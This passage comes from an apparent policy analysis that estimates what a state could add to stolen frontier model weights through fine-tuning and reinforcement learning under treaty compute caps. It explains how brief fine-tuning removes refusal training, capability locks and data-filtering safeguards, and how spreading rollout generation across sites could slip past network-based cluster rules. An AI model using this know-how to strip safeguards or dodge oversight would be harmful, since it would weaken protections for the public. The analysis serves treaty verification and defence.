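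A state that met resistance could probably overcome it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct examples instead of its own attempts. On the biology questions with the search tool, ten steps of fine-tuning raised the locked model's accuracy from 80% to 98%. On the general programming tasks, about 100 steps fully restored its performance, even though the examples came from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Thieves could probably use the same method to undo a lock that an owner had added to deter them. Fine-tuning is less certain to work on tasks that no other available model can do, because the state would have no source of correct examples. Jang and colleagues suggest using examples from easier tasks instead, but leave that for future work.

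## Estimating what fine-tuning would add

Fine-tuning takes less compute than any other way of changing a stolen model, and much of its effect is to bring out abilities the model already has. How much it adds beyond that depends on what the owner left out of training and what data the state can supply.

### Methods and cost

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. If the model is very large, 16 unregistered chips may not have enough memory for it.

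Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights are in large grids. A grid W of 8,192 by 8,192 contains 67 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192. Multiplying B by A gives a grid as large as W, but B and A together contain only 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The algorithm has to store gradients and histories only for B and A.

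Continued pre-training uses the same next-token prediction as the original pre-training, on text from a chosen domain. It usually uses much more text than fine-tuning does. The coding company Cursor has done this with another developer's open weights. Scher and colleagues would count continued pre-training toward the post-training cap.

A simple rule gives the approximate cost of all three:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

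For each token, predicting takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Training takes about four more operations per parameter, two to pass the error back through the layers and two to calculate how the parameter should change. LoRA skips most of the last two, so its multiplier is closer to 4 than 6, though it reduces memory use much more than arithmetic.

Active parameters can be a small part of the total. MAI-Thinking-1, for example, has a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion for each token (Microsoft AI, 2026). The table applies the rule to a model of about that size and to a much larger one. The times assume 16 H100s at the 15 to 35% utilisation that Denain and Wu use for supervised fine-tuning.

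| Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Relative to 10^22 | Relative to 10^23 | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 1 billion | 1.9 × 10^20 | 2% | 0.2% | 10–23 hours |
| 32 billion | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10^22 | 1.9 times | 19% | 40–94 days |
| 300 billion | 1 billion | 1.8 × 10^21 | 18% | 1.8% | 4–9 days |
| 300 billion | 100 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 | 18 times | 1.8 times | 1–2.4 years |

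A state could therefore train either model on a billion tokens without declaring anything. With less than 10^22 FLOP, it could train the smaller model on about 52 billion tokens or the larger on about 5.6 billion.

These times only apply if the model fits in memory. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Even at half a byte each, the parameters would take up 1,400 GB, more than the 1,280 GB that the draft allows an unregistered cluster. LoRA doesn't solve this problem, because the chips must still hold the original weights to make predictions.

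### Unlocking, adding knowledge and changing habits

Suppose a stolen model scores 30% on a biology test and 60% after fine-tuning. It may have learned some biology, but the gain has two other possible explanations, neither of which means it knows more than the source model.

One is that the model has stopped refusing. Owners train their models to decline some requests, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, this training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses an ability without removing it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. This takes negligible compute by the standards of any treaty. Many owners also run separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, but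 these are outside the weights, so they don't constrain the thief.

The owner already has any ability that the state unlocks this way. For example, OpenAI runs internal tests with a "helpful-only" version of its o3 model, which doesn't refuse requests.

The other explanation is that the model has picked up better habits, such as giving answers in the expected format or using a tool at the right moment. Some of these habits are useful in real work, while others help only on the test. O'Brien and colleagues found a case of the latter by accident when they trained models on biology documents that another model had deliberately filled with errors. The models' scores on a biology test often went up. They suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. On the original version of that test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%.

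New knowledge has to come from text that the owner didn't have, left out or used too little of. A state may have plenty of such text, including technical manuals, internal reports, private code and anything written since the owner finished training. If the text covers an important subject, fine-tuning on it can give the adapted model more knowledge of that subject than the source model has.

To measure how much knowledge the state has added, an analyst should compare the adapted model with a version of the source model that doesn't refuse, give both the same tools, and use questions that aren't multiple-choice. Comparing the adapted model with the public product will usually make fine-tuning look more powerful than it is.

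### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They started from a nearly final checkpoint, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning, and used OpenAI's training system.

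OpenAI had in mind an attacker who could spend at least $1 million on chip time but couldn't build such a model from scratch. At $4 an hour for an H100, $1 million buys 250,000 hours. At 5 to 20% utilisation, that would provide 0.4 to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, enough to roughly reach the post-training cap or go well beyond it. This budget describes the attacker and isn't a record of what OpenAI spent.

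For biology, the researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which doesn't necessarily reduce its general ability, and then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser. They compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with the helpful-only o3. For cybersecurity, they used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and compared the result only with the ordinary o3, which very rarely refused such tasks.

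The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long-answer questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline. But on OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one, by one point, and it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model had not reached the company's "High" risk level in either domain. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

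Cybersecurity training improved the models very little. Scores on the hardest puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions and two ways of using repeated attempts each added no more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to ending refusals and adding the browser. Neither change helped with hacking, because the original model never refused those tasks and browsing rarely produced anything useful. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

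This is fairly good evidence that specialist training adds little to a model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning. A thief would probably have a worse training system than OpenAI. But the training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and the researchers didn't try continued pre-training. A state with better data could get further.

The best models have also improved a lot since then. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks, at the end of 2025. Kimi K3 now solves some of them. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a government test in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 attack steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Someone who steals a frontier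 model today gets the persistence and tool use that gpt-oss lacked.

This could make specialist training either more or less useful. A model that manages its time well can benefit more from lessons about hacking, but it may also have less left to learn. Moonshot's figures suggest that large gains are still possible. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. After much more post-training, a version of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 90.5%.

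That is a far bigger jump than OpenAI achieved, but Moonshot hasn't published how much compute it took, and it may have been far more than 10^23 FLOP. Kimi K3 may also have been unusually weak at hacking for such a strong model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one possible reason. A US official alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude. If so, those answers would have included little about hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests.

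Which model the thief steals probably matters more than the fine-tuning. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran gpt-oss and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the same week, on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. Gpt-oss scored 42.2% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%. None of OpenAI's attempts to improve gpt-oss's hacking skills came close to a 23-point gain, although OpenAI used different tests.

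### Restoring what the owner filtered out

An owner can also remove text about a dangerous subject from the training data, so the model never learns it. This is harder to undo than a refusal, because the state has to teach the model the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 to 9% of documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject but no worse on unrelated tests. They then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers of the kind they had removed, over 10,000 steps. The models showed substantial resistance to this training throughout, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards.

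But 305 million tokens is not a lot of training. By the rule for estimating training compute, it takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP on a model of that size, roughly an eight-hundredth of the monitored threshold. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think good data may be the real obstacle. Their collection had only 24,453 documents, and its creators had spent over $200,000 on it and related datasets and tests. The need for such data would deter an amateur much more than a state with its own laboratories.

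The filtered models also answered well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the prompt. If the state has the right documents and needs only facts from them, it may not have to train the model.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how the training needed to restore an ability grows with model size. Their models predict missing parts of protein sequences instead of words. The researchers left viral proteins out of the pretraining data, then trained the models on those proteins until they predicted viral sequences as well as unfiltered models did.

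| Parameters | FLOP to restore the ability | Share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 2.9–4.4 × 10^17 | 0.10–0.16% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10^18 | 0.33–0.37% |
| 3 billion | 1.4–2.4 × 10^19 | 0.25–0.42% |

The shares come from applying the cost rule to each model's 315 billion pre-training tokens. Restoring even the largest model cost only $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* at less than $100 if the data is already available.

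Two simple ways of scaling this up to a frontier model give quite different estimates. The 3-billion-parameter model needed about 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens. If a model with 300 billion active parameters needed the same number, fine-tuning would take 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the monitored threshold. If fine-tuning needed the same share of pre-training compute, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take 5 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the post-training cap but well above the level at which the state would have to declare the run.

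Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens, so the lower estimate may be too low. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) did not find this pattern in language models. Extrapolating from 3 billion parameters to hundreds of billions is questionable, especially when the extrapolation is also from proteins to language.

Rathi and Radford removed medical text from training data word by word and found that their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was about 30. These factors measure how far the filtered model has fallen behind, but they are easy to misread as the compute needed to catch up. Catching up takes much less compute, because the model already understands language and related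 subjects.

Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models in both studies, but neither tested a model close to the frontier. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) raises the concern that frontier models learn so efficiently that the few examples a filter misses could be enough to teach them the filtered material. A mild filter may do almost nothing. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data it used for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction.

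Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 is a rare example from near the frontier. Maier explains that the company removed security-related data from mid-training (a late stage of pre-training on selected data) and from reinforcement learning because the model had become good at hacking as a by-product of general training. The version with the data removed solved 81.0% of the exploit tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for the version without the cuts.

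A state that started from the released weights would therefore have only 9.5 points to regain on that test. Nobody has publicly measured how much training this would take. Training on text alone might not be enough, because Moonshot also removed reinforcement learning tasks, and the state would need similar ones. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because offensive and defensive skills overlap so much. Moonshot's small reduction suggests that making it work without also damaging ordinary coding is at least difficult.

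### What specialisation costs

Training a model on one subject can make it worse at others, which researchers call forgetting, because the model uses many of the same weights for different subjects. In Maiwald and colleagues' model with 650 million parameters, the training that restored the viral ability reduced prediction error on viral proteins by 0.36 to 0.44 nats (a unit of prediction error) and raised it on other proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. The state would probably accept that increase in error on other proteins.

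The loss could be much larger after 100 billion tokens of continued pre-training, especially if the state starts from a final checkpoint. Long training on ordinary documents makes the model more likely to continue documents and less likely to follow instructions or use tools. The state could mix in general text to preserve the model's broader knowledge, but that uses compute. If half of the tokens were general, the state could train a model with 300 billion active parameters on only about 2.8 billion tokens of domain text before reaching 10^22 FLOP.

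Training on general text wouldn't preserve the model's skill with tools, so the state might have to repeat some of the owner's post-training without the owner's tasks and scoring programs. LoRA reduces the risk of losing such skills because it changes the model less, but for the same reason it is usually worse at teaching a model a lot of new material.

Forgetting matters less if the state doesn't need one model to do everything. It can keep an untouched copy of the stolen weights and train separate specialist models for hacking, biology or anything else. With LoRA, each specialist is a small file that the state loads alongside the original weights. The state would notice the loss mainly on tasks that need knowledge from several specialties at once.

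## Pricing a reinforcement learning run

Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than fine-tuning because the model has to generate its training data as well as train on it. With 10^23 FLOP, a state could run roughly 800,000 to 8 million long attempts at tasks, depending mostly on the size of the stolen model. DeepSeek probably used less than 10^23 FLOP to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025.

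### One training step

In each step of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes a group of complete attempts, or rollouts, at one task, and a program scores each of them, for example with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The algorithm then converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than its group. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the formula that DeepSeek used for R1:

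A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

In this formula, r_i is the score of rollout i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the scores in the group.

Suppose two of eight rollouts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73 and each failure has −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. The size of the advantage determines how strongly the algorithm makes a rollout more or less likely. If seven of eight pass, each pass has an advantage of 0.38 and the single failure has −2.65, so a rare result affects the weights more than a common one.

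The algorithm also limits how far a single step can move the model. It gives no further credit for changing a rollout's probability beyond a set ratio, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but didn't stop it.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the scores. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and arithmetic. But a rollout's advantage then depends entirely on the other rollouts in its group, so developers often generate far more rollouts per task, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

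Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a trivial difference in score into a large penalty. Suppose all eight rollouts pass, but one scores 0.99 instead of 1 because its answer was a little long. Because the standard deviation is tiny, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, as if it had failed completely. When training its coding model, Cursor avoided this by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

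### What a token costs

Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter. The update takes about 6 more, as in fine-tuning, because the training program has to run the finished rollout through the model again before it can calculate the changes. Together:

FLOP ≈ 8 × active parameters × generated tokens

The table shows how much training each limit would allow if rollouts averaged 50,000 tokens, a plausible length for a task in which the model writes, runs and corrects software.

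| Active parameters | Compute | Tokens | Rollouts | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 10^22 FLOP | 39 billion | 780,000 | 98,000 |
| 32 billion | 10^23 FLOP | 390 billion | 7.8 million | 980,000 |
| 300 billion | 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 billion | 83,000 | 10,000 |
| 300 billion | 10^23 FLOP | 42 billion | 830,000 | 104,000 |

DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its later model V3.2, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). A state training a model with 300 billion active parameters could try fewer than half of those tasks once each with 10^22 FLOP, or all of them about four times with 10^23 FLOP. Shorter tasks would help a lot, since rollouts of 10,000 tokens take a fifth as much compute.

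The figure of 8 doesn't include attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that, during generation, attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens in DeepSeek's design, or about 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B. In a rollout of 50,000 tokens, the average token has 25,000 before it. With attention included, the total would be about 12 operations per active parameter for a design like Llama's and 18 for one like DeepSeek's. The state could then run two-thirds as many rollouts as in the table with Llama's design and fewer than half as many with DeepSeek's.

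Running each rollout through the reference copy adds another 2 operations per active parameter. The compute needed for scoring depends on the task. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) treats it as negligible for mathematics, where a short program can compare the model's answer with the right one. Using another AI model to grade the rollouts takes much more compute. The developers of Thomson 1 set aside 32 NVIDIA B200 chips for grading throughout each reinforcement learning stage, according to *Thomson* (2026). *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts grading separately from generation and updates, and warns that grading can end up using most of a developer's compute.

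Some rollouts take fewer than 8 operations per active parameter. If every rollout in a group gets the same score, the state can skip the update and use compute only for generation.

### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

DeepSeek started from the base checkpoint of V3, which has 37 billion active parameters. It first trained R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning, on mathematics, coding and logic problems that a program could score. R1-Zero's average score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's output to help train R1, which gave more readable answers and handled general requests better.

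The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. The total is 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. This total excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model.

At peak speed, 147,000 H800-hours would provide 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 5 to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, they would provide 2.6 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which is at or below the post-training cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. By this estimate, DeepSeek could have trained R1 legally if it had declared the work and inspectors had approved it. But before DeepSeek disclosed the hours, Epoch AI had estimated that R1-Zero's training alone took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about six times the cap, in which case the draft would have prohibited R1.

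Epoch AI's estimate was too high because Epoch AI had to guess the number of rollouts. It assumed 65,536 per step, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, and said this was its largest source of uncertainty. Guo and colleagues later disclosed that DeepSeek used 512 per step, 16 for each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to 5.3 million rollouts, about a hundredth of what Epoch AI had assumed.

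Because the number of rollouts is known, the compute can be estimated from tokens without guessing the utilisation. Epoch AI read an average rollout length of about 4,000 tokens from DeepSeek's charts of roughly the first 8,000 steps, after which the rollouts became substantially longer. Another version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives average lengths of about 6,100 tokens for the mathematics examples and 7,400 for the coding examples that DeepSeek later used for fine-tuning. If R1-Zero's rollouts averaged 4,000 to 8,000 tokens over the whole run, it generated 21 to 43 billion tokens.

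R1-Zero's training took 0.9 to 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming 12 operations per active parameter to allow for the reference copy and DeepSeek's compute-heavy attention. The whole project took about 1.4 to 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP if DeepSeek used the remaining chip-hours equally efficiently. This is probably the best of the three estimates, since the average length is the only large unknown. By this estimate, R1 is well below the post-training cap and only slightly above the level at which a developer would have to declare the run.

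The same training would take more compute on a larger stolen model. Repeating R1-Zero's run on a model with 300 billion active parameters would take about 0.8 to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so a state might or might not be able to finish it within the cap.

### Other disclosed runs

The token count also implies that DeepSeek used its chips at only about 3 to 5% of peak speed while training R1-Zero. This was not unusually low. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) covers the training of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The final training stages of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, which were mostly reinforcement learning, took 97,000 H100-hours, and the model learned from about 18.7 billion tokens in that time. At 8 operations per parameter per token, that is 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.4% of what the chips could have done at peak speed.

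Generation caused most of the delay. It needs a third as much arithmetic as the update but took about eight times as long. The chips that calculated the updates sat idle roughly 75% of the time. *EngGPT2* (2026), which covers a smaller model, also reports utilisation well below 10% during post-training.

Utilisation of 1 to 5% therefore looks more realistic than 5 to 20%, at least with the software these developers had. At that rate, a state with 16 H100s would need five months to two years to use 10^22 FLOP, instead of one to five months. Better software could shorten that time, so an inspector shouldn't rely on the slower estimate.

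A few other developers have disclosed the size of their runs:

- *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports a full run on 512 H800s within three weeks, at a rental cost of about $530,000.
- The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* relays an Epoch AI figure of 140,000 H100-hours for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. This may include some supervised fine-tuning.
- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model to reason on 256 H100s for about 44 hours.
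- *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports only 763 chip-hours on H200s, which are about as fast as H100s at arithmetic. The main phase of continued pre-training took about 25,000.

| Model | Chip-hours | FLOP at 5–20% utilisation | FLOP at 1–5% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | up to 258,000 | 0.46–1.8 × 10^23 | 0.9–4.6 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | 0.26–1.0 × 10^23 | 0.5–2.6 × 10^22 |
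| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 | 0.25–1.0 × 10^23 | 0.5–2.5 × 10^22 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 97,000 | 1.7–6.9 × 10^22 | 0.3–1.7 × 10^22 |
| 32B model in *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 11,000 | 2.0–8.0 × 10^21 | 0.4–2.0 × 10^21 |
| Indic-first model | 763 | 1.4–5.4 × 10^20 | 0.3–1.4 × 10^20 |

Only MiniMax-M1 could clearly have exceeded the cap, and only if MiniMax achieved high utilisation. However, none of these developers was at the frontier, and the leading American companies don't publish comparable figures.

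The table also covers only final runs. Morrison and colleagues found that 91 to 93% of the compute for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning went to development, such as trying different rewards and settings. If a state needed as much experimentation for a final run of 10^22 FLOP, it would use between 1.1 and 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total, which would exceed the cap if inspectors added the runs together. The state could skip some of the experimentation by copying settings from published reports, though those settings may not suit a much larger model.

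### Reinforcement learning's share of frontier training

DeepSeek's 147,000 hours were about 5.5% of the 2.66 million that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for pre-training. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that the developers of Qwen were using around 5% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. They thought Google had likely used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

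OpenAI seems to have relied more on reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel believe that it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training alone. OpenAI reported using ten times as much reasoning compute for o3 as for o1, according to The Decoder. Josh You of Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that if this pace continued, reasoning training could match the total training compute of leading models as early as 2026, after which its growth would have to slow to about fourfold a year.

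No company has published figures that would show whether this happened. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the public data on scaling reinforcement learning thin.

Small-scale experiments suggest that 5% is less than the ideal share. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are thousands of times smaller than frontier ones, so the trend may not continue.

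Even the low estimates imply that a thief could do far less reinforcement learning than the owner did. Suppose the owner used 10^26 FLOP for training, 5% of it for reinforcement learning. That 5% is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 50 times the post-training cap. If the share was 28%, it is 280 times the cap. A state that stayed within the cap could therefore do only 0.4 to 2% as much reinforcement learning as the owner. With a stolen final checkpoint, this would add to the reinforcement learning the owner had already done, whereas a base checkpoint would have had none.

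### Why the chips don't need fast connections

In pre-training, all the chips work on the same update and exchange large amounts of data at every step, so developers put them close together and connect them with very fast links. In reinforcement learning, any group of chips that can hold the model can generate rollouts independently. Each group needs the new weights after each update but sends back only text, about a few hundred kilobytes for a 50,000-token rollout. Only the chips that calculate the updates need fast links to one another.

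Some developers already use chips that are far apart for ordinary commercial reasons. Cursor's training job for Composer 2 used AI chips in three regions, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters across up to four regions and came within 9% of the speed of a single well-connected data centre, partly because each step changed only about 1% of the weights.

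A treaty rule that defines a cluster by its network speed could therefore work for pre-training but fail for reinforcement learning. For example, a rule might count chips together only if links of at least 100 gigabits a second connect them. Connections between regions typically carry 1 to 10 gigabits a second, so ten groups of 16 chips linked at those speeds would count as ten small clusters, even if they were all generating rollouts for the same model. A better rule would count all the chips that contribute to one training job, however they are connected.

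If the state spreads the run across several sites, every site needs a full copy of the stolen weights and enough memory to run them, and each additional site is another place that an inspector or informant could find.

A limit on total FLOP would still apply, because it doesn't depend on where the chips are. But inspectors would have to recognise that a site generating rollouts was part of a training run. Morrison and colleagues point out that generating rollouts is functionally identical to running a finished model for users. An inspector who looked only at the chips' workload could easily mistake the site for an ordinary AI service, and would have to trace where the generated text went to tell the difference.

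## Estimating how much reinforcement learning would add

The improvement a state could get from 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning on a stolen model depends mainly on the training its owner has already done. Starting from a base checkpoint, this much training could plausibly produce half of the improvement available from a given set of tasks. If the owner has already spent 10^25 FLOP on the same tasks, another 10^23 would add almost nothing, so the state would need to train on tasks that the owner neglected.

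### How performance rises with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how performance grows during reinforcement learning. In most of their experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of the training, with 16 attempts at each. The average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

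R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R(C) is the pass rate at that point, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000. The fitted formula had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the actual pass rates stayed close to its predictions. Three repeats of a smaller run suggest that such ceilings are accurate to within about two percentage points. A power law, which researchers normally use for pre-training, did much worse. When fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

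Many changes to the training method affected only how fast the model approached its ceiling, but some changed the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 raised it from 61% to 64.5%, but also moved the midpoint from about 2,500 chip-hours to 11,300. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, had a ceiling of 71% and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the compute.

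How much reinforcement learning would add therefore depends heavily on the quality of the stolen model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* supports this with models trained from scratch on chess games and then on chess puzzles. Models with better pre-training scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and longer pre-training also made them improve faster. A billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics.

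The curve may not always be S-shaped. Most runs stop well before the ceiling, and up to the point where they stop, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as an S-curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both to the first 200 steps of training Qwen3-14B, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The straight line predicted the later scores better when the training data was only mathematics, but when coding problems were added, the model levelled off and the S-curve predicted better. Both fits were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

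Khatri's and Cheng's groups checked the predictions from their curves over only a two- to threefold increase in compute. Using such a curve to compare 10^23 with 10^25 FLOP, a hundredfold difference, requires extrapolating much further.

### The same compute on a base and a final checkpoint

Suppose a base checkpoint passes 25% of a set of tasks, the ceiling is 65%, B is 1.7 (as in the 100,000-hour run), and the midpoint is 10^23 FLOP. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in chip-hours, so their midpoint has to be converted to FLOP. It was about 10,900 hours on NVIDIA GB200 chips, each of which can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. At 1 to 5% utilisation, that is 1 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on as many tokens would take about 0.4 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

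The table shows what the state would gain by adding 10^23 FLOP.

| Owner's earlier reinforcement learning on these tasks | Pass rate when stolen | Pass rate after 10^23 more FLOP | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base checkpoint) | 25.0% | 45.0% | 20 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 45.0% | 55.6% | 10.6 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 64.2% | 64.3% | 0.1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 65.0% | 65.0% | less than 0.001 |

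In the last row, the state adds only 1% to the compute the owner has already used. A different midpoint wouldn't raise the gain much, because even at the midpoint, where the curve is steepest, 1% more compute adds only (1.7 / 4) × 40 × ln(1.01) = 0.17 points. The gain is also small if the true relation is a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If each tenfold increase adds 20 points, 1% more compute adds 0.09.

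The gain from a base checkpoint is much more sensitive to the midpoint. If the midpoint were 10^24 FLOP, the formula would give a gain of only 0.8 points instead of 20. That is probably too low, because the formula doesn't describe the start of training well. Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate rose rapidly during roughly the first 1,000 steps, and they left this period out of most of their fits. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, probably used less than 2 × 10^22 FLOP to make its large gain in competition mathematics.

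The owner's total compute can be misleading if the owner trained on many unrelated kinds of task. An owner who divided 10^25 FLOP equally among 100 kinds would have used 10^23 FLOP on each. A state that concentrated on one kind could then double the compute used on it and, in this example, gain 10.6 points. On a kind of task that the owner ignored, the state could gain up to 20 points if it could score the attempts reliably.

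However, skills from one kind of task can carry over to another, so a final checkpoint may already do fairly well on tasks its owner never trained it on. This makes the stolen model more useful but leaves less for the state to add. The carry-over is hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems, and on many tests in other subjects one model improved while the other got worse.

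### Longer reasoning and the value of each attempt

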